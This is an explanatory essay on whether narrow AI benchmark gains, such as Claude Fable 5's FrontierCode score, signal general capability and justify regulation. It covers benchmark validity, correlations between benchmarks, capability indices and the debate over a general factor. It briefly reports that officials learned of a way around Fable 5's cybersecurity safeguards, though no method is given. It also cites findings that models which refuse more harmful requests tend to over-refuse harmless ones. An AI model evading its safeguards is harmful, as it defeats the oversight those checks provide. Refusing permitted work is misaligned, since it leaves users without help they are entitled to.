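# Do narrow capability gains justify concern about AI, and what would evidence of general capability show?

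## What are narrow gains, general capability and regulatory concern?

A narrow gain in artificial intelligence (AI) is an improvement on one task or in one field, such as programming, mathematics or finding security flaws in software. General capability is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. AI systems keep making narrow gains, and people disagree about how governments should respond. Some think certain narrow gains are enough to justify new rules, while others first want evidence of broad ability and real-world effects.

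One such gain came on FrontierCode, a benchmark that compares AI systems on 150 programming tasks, which the software company Cognition released on 8 June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects, who decide which changes enter a shared codebase, built the tasks from their own projects. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that a maintainer would treat as grounds for rejection; otherwise its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets. On the 50 hardest tasks, the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4%. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 within days, and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports scores of 29.3% for the new model and the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8.

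Strictly, a regulator may conclude from that only that the newer model does more than twice as well as the older one on a particular set of hard programming tasks, under Cognition's marking scheme. The size of the gain depends on the benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, which also tests real software problems, The Decoder reports 80.3% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8, a rise of about a sixth. Scores also vary with the tasks counted. On FrontierCode, Opus 4.8 scores 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. None of these figures directly measures whether the model could break into a bank's network or do an accountant's job. Regulators face the same question about what such gains show with each release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports further gains in coding, reasoning and vision only five months later.

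### Two senses of "narrow"

The word "narrow" can describe a system or a gain. A narrow system is built for a single kind of task. The usual example is AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, by four games to one, but it was useless for anything except Go. A narrow gain is an improvement on one task by any kind of system. Fable 5 is a general-purpose model, which means that its developers didn't train it for one particular task and people can use it for many.

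A narrow system's task limits what can go wrong and determines what an evaluator should test. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why regulators find such systems easier to handle. The designers define a task through examples with known answers. An evaluator holds some examples back, runs the system on them and counts the errors, and a second evaluator can repeat the test. Developers usually have to rebuild the system to use it for a different task. A general-purpose language model learns mainly by predicting missing words in a very large body of text, and the internal representation it forms is useful for many tasks that nobody trained it on. Evaluators have no obvious task to test, so they test broad qualities such as reasoning and hope that the results are relevant to actual uses.

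AlphaGo's victory therefore raised few questions about anything but Go, whereas the FrontierCode score belongs to a model that could already read charts, analyse company accounts and answer questions about biology. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported improvements in several of these fields at once. It also reported a gene therapy result, in which its new generation of models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They did this better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The test was Anthropic's own, and shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in that setting. Still, AlphaGo could not have done anything similar. Researchers study how regularly gains in different fields occur together by measuring correlations between benchmarks.

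The line between narrow and general systems is not perfectly sharp. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered chess as well as Go. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, even count AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt it to many problems in biology. But all those problems concern molecules, so for most purposes it makes more sense to call AlphaFold narrow.

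### What a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a 2026 paper, notes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. The bar exam shows why that is risky. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this result reveals remarkably little about the model's ability to practise law. The exam gives much weight to recalling legal knowledge, which language models do very well, and little to practical skills that are hard to test in a standard format.

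A system can also score highly without having the broader ability the score suggests. Melanie Mitchell (2024), in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, lists four ways this happens. The questions may have been in the training data. The system may be reusing patterns from many similar questions it has seen. It may have found a shortcut, as when an image classifier that appeared to recognise skin cancer relied partly on rulers, which were more common in photographs of malignant growths. Or the test may not predict performance outside it the way it does for people. Someone who passes the bar exam can usually also hold a conversation with a client and notice a missed deadline, so examiners need not check these skills separately, but they would have to with a machine.

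Poor validity affects policy as well as science. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between tests and the abilities they supposedly measure can lead to policies that lack robust evidence. FrontierCode is partly an attempt to measure coding ability more accurately. Earlier coding benchmarks checked whether a program worked, but Lu and colleagues cite experiments in which high-scoring models often wrote changes that maintainers would have refused. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the aim as code good enough to merge, meaning that a maintainer would accept it into the project.

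A checkable task (many sources say "verifiable") is one whose result people or programs can quickly and reliably judge right or wrong. One FrontierCode task asks for a single new function to handle all of a program's warning messages. An automatic test can confirm that the warnings appear. Opus 4.8 passed that part but failed the task, because in messages of several lines it used the new function only for the first line and printed the rest another way. The output is identical today, but a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. A maintainer has to judge whether that matters, and it took a maintainer to write it into the marking scheme. Legal tasks differ in the same way, since sorting requests by area of law has clear right answers, while reasonable lawyers disagree about how to draft a filing.

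Developers can also train models directly on tasks whose answers can be checked. Bengio and colleagues describe one such method for mathematics and code, "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", which rewards answers that pass a check. This suggests that progress will be fastest where answers are easy to check.

The outcome is jaggedness, the unevenness of a system's abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems but still struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in longer pieces of work. These particular weaknesses may disappear with the next model, but scores remain hard to interpret, because success on a hard problem does not guarantee success on an easier one, and a silly mistake is poor evidence that a system is harmless.

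Capability also differs from reliability and power. Capability is what a system can do under suitable conditions, and reliability is how consistently it does it. Power here means how much the system or its user can change in the world, which also depends on access, tools and permissions.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a gap between capability and reliability in many fields. AlphaZero became superhuman after a few hours of playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and limit how fast a system can learn. They have since helped propose measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, in work summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026). An average success rate doesn't show how reliable a model is. A rate of 30% could mean that the model always solves the same three tasks in ten, or that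 it solves any given task on three attempts in ten. The second model would be a nuisance to an employer, but it may be good enough for an attacker who can recognise success and easily try again. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give about a 97% chance of at least one success.

Power can differ even where capability is the same. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure. In Fable 5, the public version, separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. As long as the classifiers work, a network defender using Mythos 5 could have much more power to find and exploit a software flaw than a member of the public using Fable 5.

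### From a score to a harm

Arguing from a benchmark result to a danger takes several steps, and most disagreements about narrow gains are about one of them. The table lists the steps for the coding case, from the benchmark score to a possible cyberattack.

| Step | In the coding case | How the argument can fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Fable 5 gets 29.3% on hard programming tasks | The marking accepts bad solutions or rejects good ones |
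| Ability | The model writes good code on unfamiliar projects | It relied on memorised answers or shortcuts |
| Use outside the test | Companies, or criminals, give it real work | It is too unreliable or expensive, or safeguards block it |
| Effect | People build software, or break into it, much faster | Some other part of the work still sets the pace |
| Harm that existing defences do not stop | An intrusion does serious damage | Defenders repair the flaw first or contain the attack |

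An argument of this kind can fail early, as it did with a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that the software company Epic found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in effect the tests included the doctor's diagnosis in the data used to predict sepsis.

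In other cases there is evidence of use and its effects, which benchmark scores cannot provide. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had completed in one day a change across 50 million lines of code that would have taken a team more than two months. This is one customer's account of one job, and Anthropic chose to publish it. On harmful use, Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' own security analyses indicate that criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. This does not show how much damage those groups would have done without the tools.

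A conclusion can be unlikely even when each step toward it is likely. For illustration, if each of the four steps from score to harm had a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all four would hold only 24% of the time. A regulator might find 24% enough to act on if the harm were grave and the remedy imposed little burden. Each of the following questions concerns one or more of these steps, and how strong a step needs to be depends on the proposed response.

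### Four levels of concern

"Regulatory concern" covers measures that impose very different burdens. The least burdensome is monitoring, in which a public body follows the scores, runs its own tests and asks questions. This takes staff and computing time but does not restrict what developers do.

A second level is requiring companies to disclose information such as test results, serious incidents or safety plans. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they intend to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such practices were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of them by law. Disclosure takes up developers' time and may reveal some commercial secrets.

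Requiring tests and safeguards goes further, since the rules then affect the product and the people who use it. The classifiers Anthropic voluntarily adopted for Fable 5 give some idea of the burden on users. They intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic acknowledged that they sometimes caught harmless requests. For a time, most questions about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, which would have affected biologists more than accountants.

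The most burdensome level is restricting a model or pausing its development, and Fable 5 was soon restricted. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. By Anthropic's account, officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept users from Fable 5's cybersecurity skills, so the coding score does not seem to have been the reason. The company replied that the technique worked in only one instance and would draw similar abilities out of rival models that faced no such order. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through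 a fair and transparent process with a basis in law. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

Evidence that supports one of these levels may be much too weak to support the next. A doubled score on a coding benchmark is a good reason to look more closely at a model, because looking takes little effort. A government would want to know much more about the later steps in the table before switching the model off.

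The dispute is about how much more evidence is needed, and for which policy measures. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that rapid progress on benchmarks is a poor guide to AI's impact, because its benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, which is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts much of what they write about benchmarks and reliability but argues that they understate how far AI could change human life. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society open to serious harm.

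## How much does a rise in one score say about a system's other abilities?

Regulators who do not want to wait for conclusive data can look at how scores on different benchmarks have moved together so far. If models that program well nearly always answer biology questions well too, a rise in a model's programming score is some evidence that it has also improved at biology, even before anyone tests it.

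Scores on different benchmarks tend to move together. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the models tested on both. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. Across 17 benchmarks (Epoch's method note counts 15), the median correlation was 0.73. When Epoch sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

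The difference between those last two figures is small. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.79 means that whichever of two models does better on one test also does better on the other about four times in five. At 0.68, this happens about three times in four. Knowing that two tests are both about coding therefore helps only a little in predicting which model will do better. The figures are rough, since some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common.

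Predicting a model's missing scores is closer to what a regulator needs. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and built a method for predicting the missing ones. They tested it on 27 models, treating each as a new release by using only data on models released earlier and some of the new model's own scores. With one randomly chosen score from the new model, the method's typical error on that model's scores was 9.2 points. The error fell to 4.8 points with five scores and 2.6 with ten. These figures understate the error because the calculation counts the scores already revealed as perfect predictions. An error of nine points is small enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but it is nearly as large as the 11-point gain that separated Fable 5 from Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. A single score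 is therefore a poor guide to how two successive releases differ.

### Epoch's single scale

The correlations encouraged Epoch to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. An individual benchmark is useful only for a short time, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. The index links easy and hard benchmarks through the models that have taken several of them, much as chess ratings link players who have never met. It assumes that

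score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here m is a model, b is a benchmark, and the left-hand side is the share of the benchmark that the model gets right. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α_b (alpha) sets how steeply the benchmark's scores rise as capability passes its difficulty. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

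After leaving out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best reproduced those scores. The scale is arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does dividing them all by some number and multiplying every slope by that number. So they gave WinoGrande, an easy language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, 2.65.

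With those values, the formula predicts 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5 on WinoGrande. On an invented test with difficulty 2.1 and slope 4, the two models would score 12% and 90%. The same difference in capability would appear as a rise of ten points on one test and 78 on the other.

Undoing the formula's S-curve turns Fable 5's rise from 13.4% to 29.3% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode into 0.99, and its rise from 69.2% to 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, also a coding benchmark, into 0.60. A single gain in capability would account for both if FrontierCode's slope were about 1.65 times as steep as SWE-Bench Pro's. But extra training on the kind of work FrontierCode tests could produce exactly the same scores, and the formula cannot distinguish these explanations with only two benchmarks.

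Although it uses only one number per model, the formula accounts for about 81% of the variation, on average, on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things, and they accept that no single number fully describes a model. Epoch AI now builds the index from 41 benchmarks and publishes separate versions for software engineering and mathematics.

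Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of models' benchmark scores, run to see what the single number leaves out. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation among models, then the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component accounted for about half the variance. The benchmarks that dominated it all had positive weights of similar size, so it works much like an overall average.

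The second component was much weaker, and only borderline distinguishable from what random data would produce. It gave positive weights to agent tasks, in which a model operates a computer or works through many steps, and negative weights to video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This pattern describes models from 2024 and 2025 and may not fit later ones.

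Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar structure in their larger table. In the parts of the table without gaps, two factors explained more than 90% of the variance, though some of those parts contained only six or seven models. Four of the five models at one end of the second factor were again Claude models, but the benchmarks divided differently. Coding and long documents were at one end, and web search, competition mathematics and the cybersecurity benchmark CyberGym were at the other. Part of this may be a division between older and newer tests. Still, CyberGym's position opposite the coding tests is a reason not to assume that a model which codes unusually well for its general level is also unusually good at finding security flaws.

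### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can improve only that ability, and when they do, the model gets better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of those abilities.

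In the history of AI, skill at one task has sometimes come with skill at others and sometimes not. AlphaGo's skill at Go brought no other skill with it. For early large language models, training on largely unselected web text was enough to overtake programs that researchers had built for particular language tasks.

A table of benchmark scores looks much the same whether abilities rise together because they share an underlying cause (a "deep" world) or because developers work on each of them (a "contingent" world). Epoch counts "Claudiness" as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training material, such as practice environments for particular industries. That spending would also fit a deep world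 if practice in one industry helped in others.

For a regulator, the two worlds differ most in the skills that nobody was working on. In a deep world, a model that improves at coding also improves at planning a laboratory experiment, whether or not its developer wanted it to. In a contingent world, the model improves at planning experiments only if somebody works on that skill, so a regulator could learn a good deal about what a model can do by asking the company what it trained for. Epoch expects broad progress to continue in either case, but in a contingent world only as long as investors keep paying for each improvement.

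As a test, Epoch proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and whose questions have not leaked into the training data, then checking whether scores on it follow the general dimension. They should do so in a deep world but not in a contingent one. But outsiders do not know what developers put in the training data, so they cannot be sure what counts as unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, which would make the world look more contingent than it is.

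Scores are harder to interpret when models have had unequal practice at a task. In one experiment, *Test-time RL alignment* prepared models for a type of task before testing them on it.

 

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, agreed much more closely after a procedure meant to give every model the same chance to get used to the task. Uneven practice had apparently been hiding a common ability, at least within mathematics. These benchmarks don't test whether that ability extends to law or biology.

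### When a shared trend produces the correlation

Two scores can also rise together even when the skills are unrelated. In an invented example, a model's scores for translating poetry and designing circuits are each the sum of a shared part, which depends on the model's release date, and a separate part that belongs to that skill alone. Across all models, the shared part has a variance of 4 and each separate part has a variance of 1. Each score then has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, and the two scores have a covariance of 4, so their correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. Among models released on the same date, the shared part is constant and only the unrelated separate parts vary, so the correlation is 0.

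That correlation of 0.8 is higher than Epoch's median, yet a model that translates poetry unusually well for its date is no more likely to design good circuits than other models from the same date. If there were five such skills instead of two, the first principal component would explain 84% of the variance.

Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data. Some benchmarks cover models released years apart, and the newer models will do better on almost any task. For example, the time-horizon tests, which measure the length of tasks a model can complete, cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Opus 4.5 in 2025.

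In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) estimated how much of the correlation between benchmarks remains after removing the trend over time. He took 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and kept only each model's distance from the line. The average correlation was still 0.71, compared with 0.82 before the correction, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The variance comparison is safer, because the paper also gives 0.82 as the average correlation for a different set of eight benchmarks. So a model that scores above the trend for its release date on one of these benchmarks usually does so on the others, and release dates cannot fully explain the correlation.

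Model size may also explain why scores rise together. Companies release large and small models at the same time, and the large ones do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analysed scores from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for model size. The thesis then fitted a different statistical model, in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than existing methods based on size.

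The correlation is still real, because size does improve performance, but what a gain implies about other abilities seems to depend on its cause. If a coding score rises because the developer built a larger model and trained it on more text of every kind, other abilities have probably risen too. If it rises after months of extra practice on programming tasks, there is less reason to expect improvement elsewhere.

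### Is the general factor a cause?

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people for over a century. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a "general intelligence", g, to explain it. Krakauer distinguishes two claims about g. The first, which few people dispute, is that a single statistical dimension summarises the scores. The second is that a single mental capacity produces them. Godfrey Thomson offered an alternative in 1916. If each test draws on many small abilities, and different tests draw on overlapping sets, the scores will correlate without any single cause.

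Language models could have a general factor for either kind of reason. Their shared basic design and training task might give them a common way of solving problems. They also learn from largely the same internet text, and their developers try to raise scores on the same well-known benchmarks.

Krakauer reasoned that a real mechanism should leave a stable pattern of strengths and weaknesses over time, so he compared models from 2023 and early 2024 with models from the following six months. In both periods, once he had removed the general factor, models that were relatively strong at school arithmetic were relatively weak at graduate-level science. But the link between competition mathematics and graduate-level science fell from 0.92 to 0.13. He calls the result mixed, and each period had too few models to expect a clear one.

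Two of his other findings need more caution than he gives them. He reports that the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, and he concludes that AI is becoming more specialised beneath its general ability. But the last group contained only four models. He also found that, after removing the general factor, the remaining correlations among five benchmarks were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. Some of that follows from arithmetic. The general factor is nearly an equal-weighted average of the five scores, so removing it leaves five remainders that add up to about zero. If these vary by similar amounts, their average correlation must be close to −0.25.

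Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one factor, which explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but up to three components are larger than chance would produce.

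The ADeLe Team, whose members have developed a rival method of evaluation, blames the disagreement on the data. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if the test-takers differ in it. If every current model can write grammatical English, that skill will not show up as a factor, however useful it is, and neither will a skill that every model lacks. The population of models also changes every few months, much faster than the human population. The team adds that most sets of benchmarks are too narrow, and that Epoch's analysis used mostly reasoning and mathematics tests.

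Their alternative is to define 18 abilities in advance, such as attention, reasoning and knowledge of particular sciences. They rate how much of each ability a question demands and compare that with a model's ability profile. On kinds of task it had not seen before, the method scored between 0.73 and 0.85 at separating the questions a model would get right from those it would get wrong, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This was for 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Unlike a single index, the method gives a regulator a reason to expect a coding gain to carry over to one task and not to another.

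Some of what looks like general ability may come from how benchmarks are scored. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Knowledge tests correlated with reasoning tests about as strongly as with other knowledge tests, as we would expect if there were a general factor. But among reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared scoring format, such as multiple choice or marking by another language model, predicted a high correlation about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

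Desai and colleagues found much less agreement among safety benchmarks. Tests of whether models refuse harmful requests often ranked the models quite differently, and models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on one widely used test of social bias tracked scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than they tracked scores on other bias benchmarks. One question, for example, asks which of two people is strong when the passage does not say, and a model can get that wrong through prejudice or careless reading. A higher score on such a test may therefore be another sign of general capability and provide little evidence about bias.

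These analyses compare models with other models, and a single scale works less well once people take the tests too. Most people score nearly perfectly on certain visual puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse, so no single ranking can fit both. In 2026, researchers extended Epoch's index to four abilities and added human groups ranging from average adults to committees of experts. They named the abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most: fluid intelligence (mainly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and an ability that mostly reflects older question-answering tests.

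By their estimate, the best models available in late August 2026 had passed every human group on scientific knowledge and matched skilled generalists on agent tasks. On abstract puzzles, the models were probably ahead of average adults but behind experts. The scientific lead mostly reflects breadth of recall. The best model scores 81% on one chemistry benchmark and specialists score 43%, but this does not make the model a better chemist.

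The estimates are based on only 6% of the possible scores, because the rest did not exist. The calculation did not converge on one answer until the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as novices at everything and that new releases usually improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. In those runs, the models were still behind average adults on the puzzles.

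### No natural unit

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a capability index cannot be used to measure the size of a gain, even though it may look as if it can. A rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but test scores have no comparable unit. Someone who gets six questions right out of ten is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but it would be odd to call them 50% better.

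Epoch's index has the same problem, because its intervals come from the formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three, because of the shape of the logistic curve. Other curves can fit the data equally well and would give different intervals. The essay compares this with IQ tests, which traditionally rank people and then assign numbers so that the results form a bell curve, which means the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 by convention.

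According to the essay, the choice of curve makes little difference to the overall picture. Replacing the index with a plain ranking of the models gives nearly the same graph, with a correlation of about 0.97. A more serious concern in the essay is that the tests change along with the models. People write and use benchmarks that separate the current leaders, and many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the newest models were especially good at. On average, these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones.

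In one of the index's best-known results, Ho and colleagues found that progress sped up in April 2024, from about 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Some of that acceleration may have come from the new tests, though by the essay's own account the evidence for this is far from conclusive.

Ho and colleagues agree that a capability score has no obvious meaning by itself. They suggest comparing differences in score with a familiar one, such as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. This makes the numbers easier to picture but does not supply a unit, because people have only a vague sense of how large that jump was. The order of the models is more reliable, and it would be enough for a rule covering every model that outperforms a particular earlier one. Claiming that capability has doubled would require a unit, which nobody has.

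### How far one jump should change a regulator's mind

A regulator can learn from a jump in a score without any such unit by estimating how likely the jump would be under each possible explanation. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a new model makes a large gain on a coding benchmark. Before seeing the result, a regulator thought it equally likely that the model's general ability had risen or that the developer had trained it only for coding. A gain this large had a probability of 0.8 if general ability rose and 0.6 if the developer trained only for coding. By Bayes' rule, the probability that general ability rose is now (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.40/0.70, or about 57%. The regulator's estimate rises only from 50% to 57% because a large coding gain was likely under both explanations.

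Suppose the model also makes a large gain on a test of a skill its developer did not target. Given the coding result, the probability of this gain was 0.5 if general ability rose and 0.05 if the developer trained for coding alone. The gain therefore raises the odds that general ability rose from 4:3 to 40:3, a probability of 93%. Without this gain, the probability would have fallen to 41%.

The second result is so informative only because the developer did not train for it. If the developer had trained for it without saying so, the probability of seeing the gain with no rise in general ability might be 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the same result would raise the regulator's estimate to only about 63%.

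Selective publication can also make a narrow gain look general. Anthropic's gene therapy result is the right kind of evidence because it came from a task Anthropic hadn't targeted, but Anthropic also chose which results to announce. Suppose a developer ran 20 unrelated tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a large gain even though only coding had improved. At least one would show a large gain 64% of the time. If a regulator chose the second test in advance and kept it from the developer, the developer could neither target the test nor pick it for its result.

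## Why do some researchers hold that narrow gains are not enough?

Some researchers would see little reason for concern even if a model did well on a second test that a regulator had chosen in advance. Some doubt that benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after. Others think recent gains come from targeted training and added software, in fields where answers are easy to check. A third group argues that a new ability changes little until people build products with it and others use them.

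Few of these researchers oppose regulation, but they question how much a narrow gain proves on its own. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought people were making too much of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. But in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, he also took the demonstration as a sign that we need to "get our regulatory and technical house in order".

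### When a test does not match its name

The argument about names has two premises and a conclusion:

- A benchmark is a limited set of tasks, which its makers often choose because the material is easy to get.
- Success on those tasks shows a general ability only if the tasks represent that ability, and the makers rarely show that they do.
- Therefore a higher score does not, by itself, show that the general ability has risen.

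Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, thought two influential benchmarks, ImageNet for recognising objects in pictures and GLUE for understanding language, had the same flaw as a museum in a children's book. The museum, which the Muppet Grover visits, is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world, but it has rooms for things like carrots and things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. ImageNet had about 20 times as many categories as the most popular image benchmarks before it, but it was still a list of objects, and nobody had derived the list from a theory of what seeing involves.

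Benchmarks began with more modest aims. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to compete on shared data, with a referee to score the entries. Anyone could check such a benchmark against the practical job of transcribing speech or translating a document. No single job corresponds to "language understanding", so it is unclear what to check GLUE against. Raji and colleagues also cite Kiri Wagstaff, who complained that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms without any apparent effect on botany or mycology. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful, and object only to treating the scores as measures of general ability.

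Melanie Mitchell, whose list of misleading test results came up earlier, focuses on how systems get their answers. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* (2025), based on her keynote lecture at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, she describes Clever Hans, a German horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official study concluded that his abilities were genuine because he could perform without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst later found that Hans was watching people's expressions to know when to stop tapping. The horse failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer or he could not see the questioner's face.

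Mitchell thinks AI researchers run too few experiments like Pfungst's. Her group tested o3, an OpenAI model, and two other reasoning models on puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids, and asked for the rule as well as the finished grid. When the models produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the models gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was meant to test.

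Her 2026 essay for The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, adds two simpler checks. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming questions published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier questions. Researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis, but all the models Apple tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such details added.

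These experiments used models that are now several generations old, so they do not show that the models of late 2026 make the same mistakes. The criticism of the tests is less dated. The 2025 review *Measuring what Matters* included a checklist to help benchmark designers establish what their tests measure, because the reviewers thought standards were still lacking. In August 2026, *Science* published a policy article calling for a fundamental rethink of how people evaluate AI progress. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a focus on human-like intelligence still influences how people discuss general AI, long after researchers gave up the Turing test as a formal benchmark.

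Some newer benchmarks, including FrontierCode, are much closer to practical work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests built around paid digital work outside coding. They expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not show that a system could do a whole job. Tests like these return to the 1980s practice of starting from a job that somebody needs done. Raji and colleagues' argument is therefore weaker against the claim that a model writes acceptable code than against the claim that it is becoming generally intelligent.

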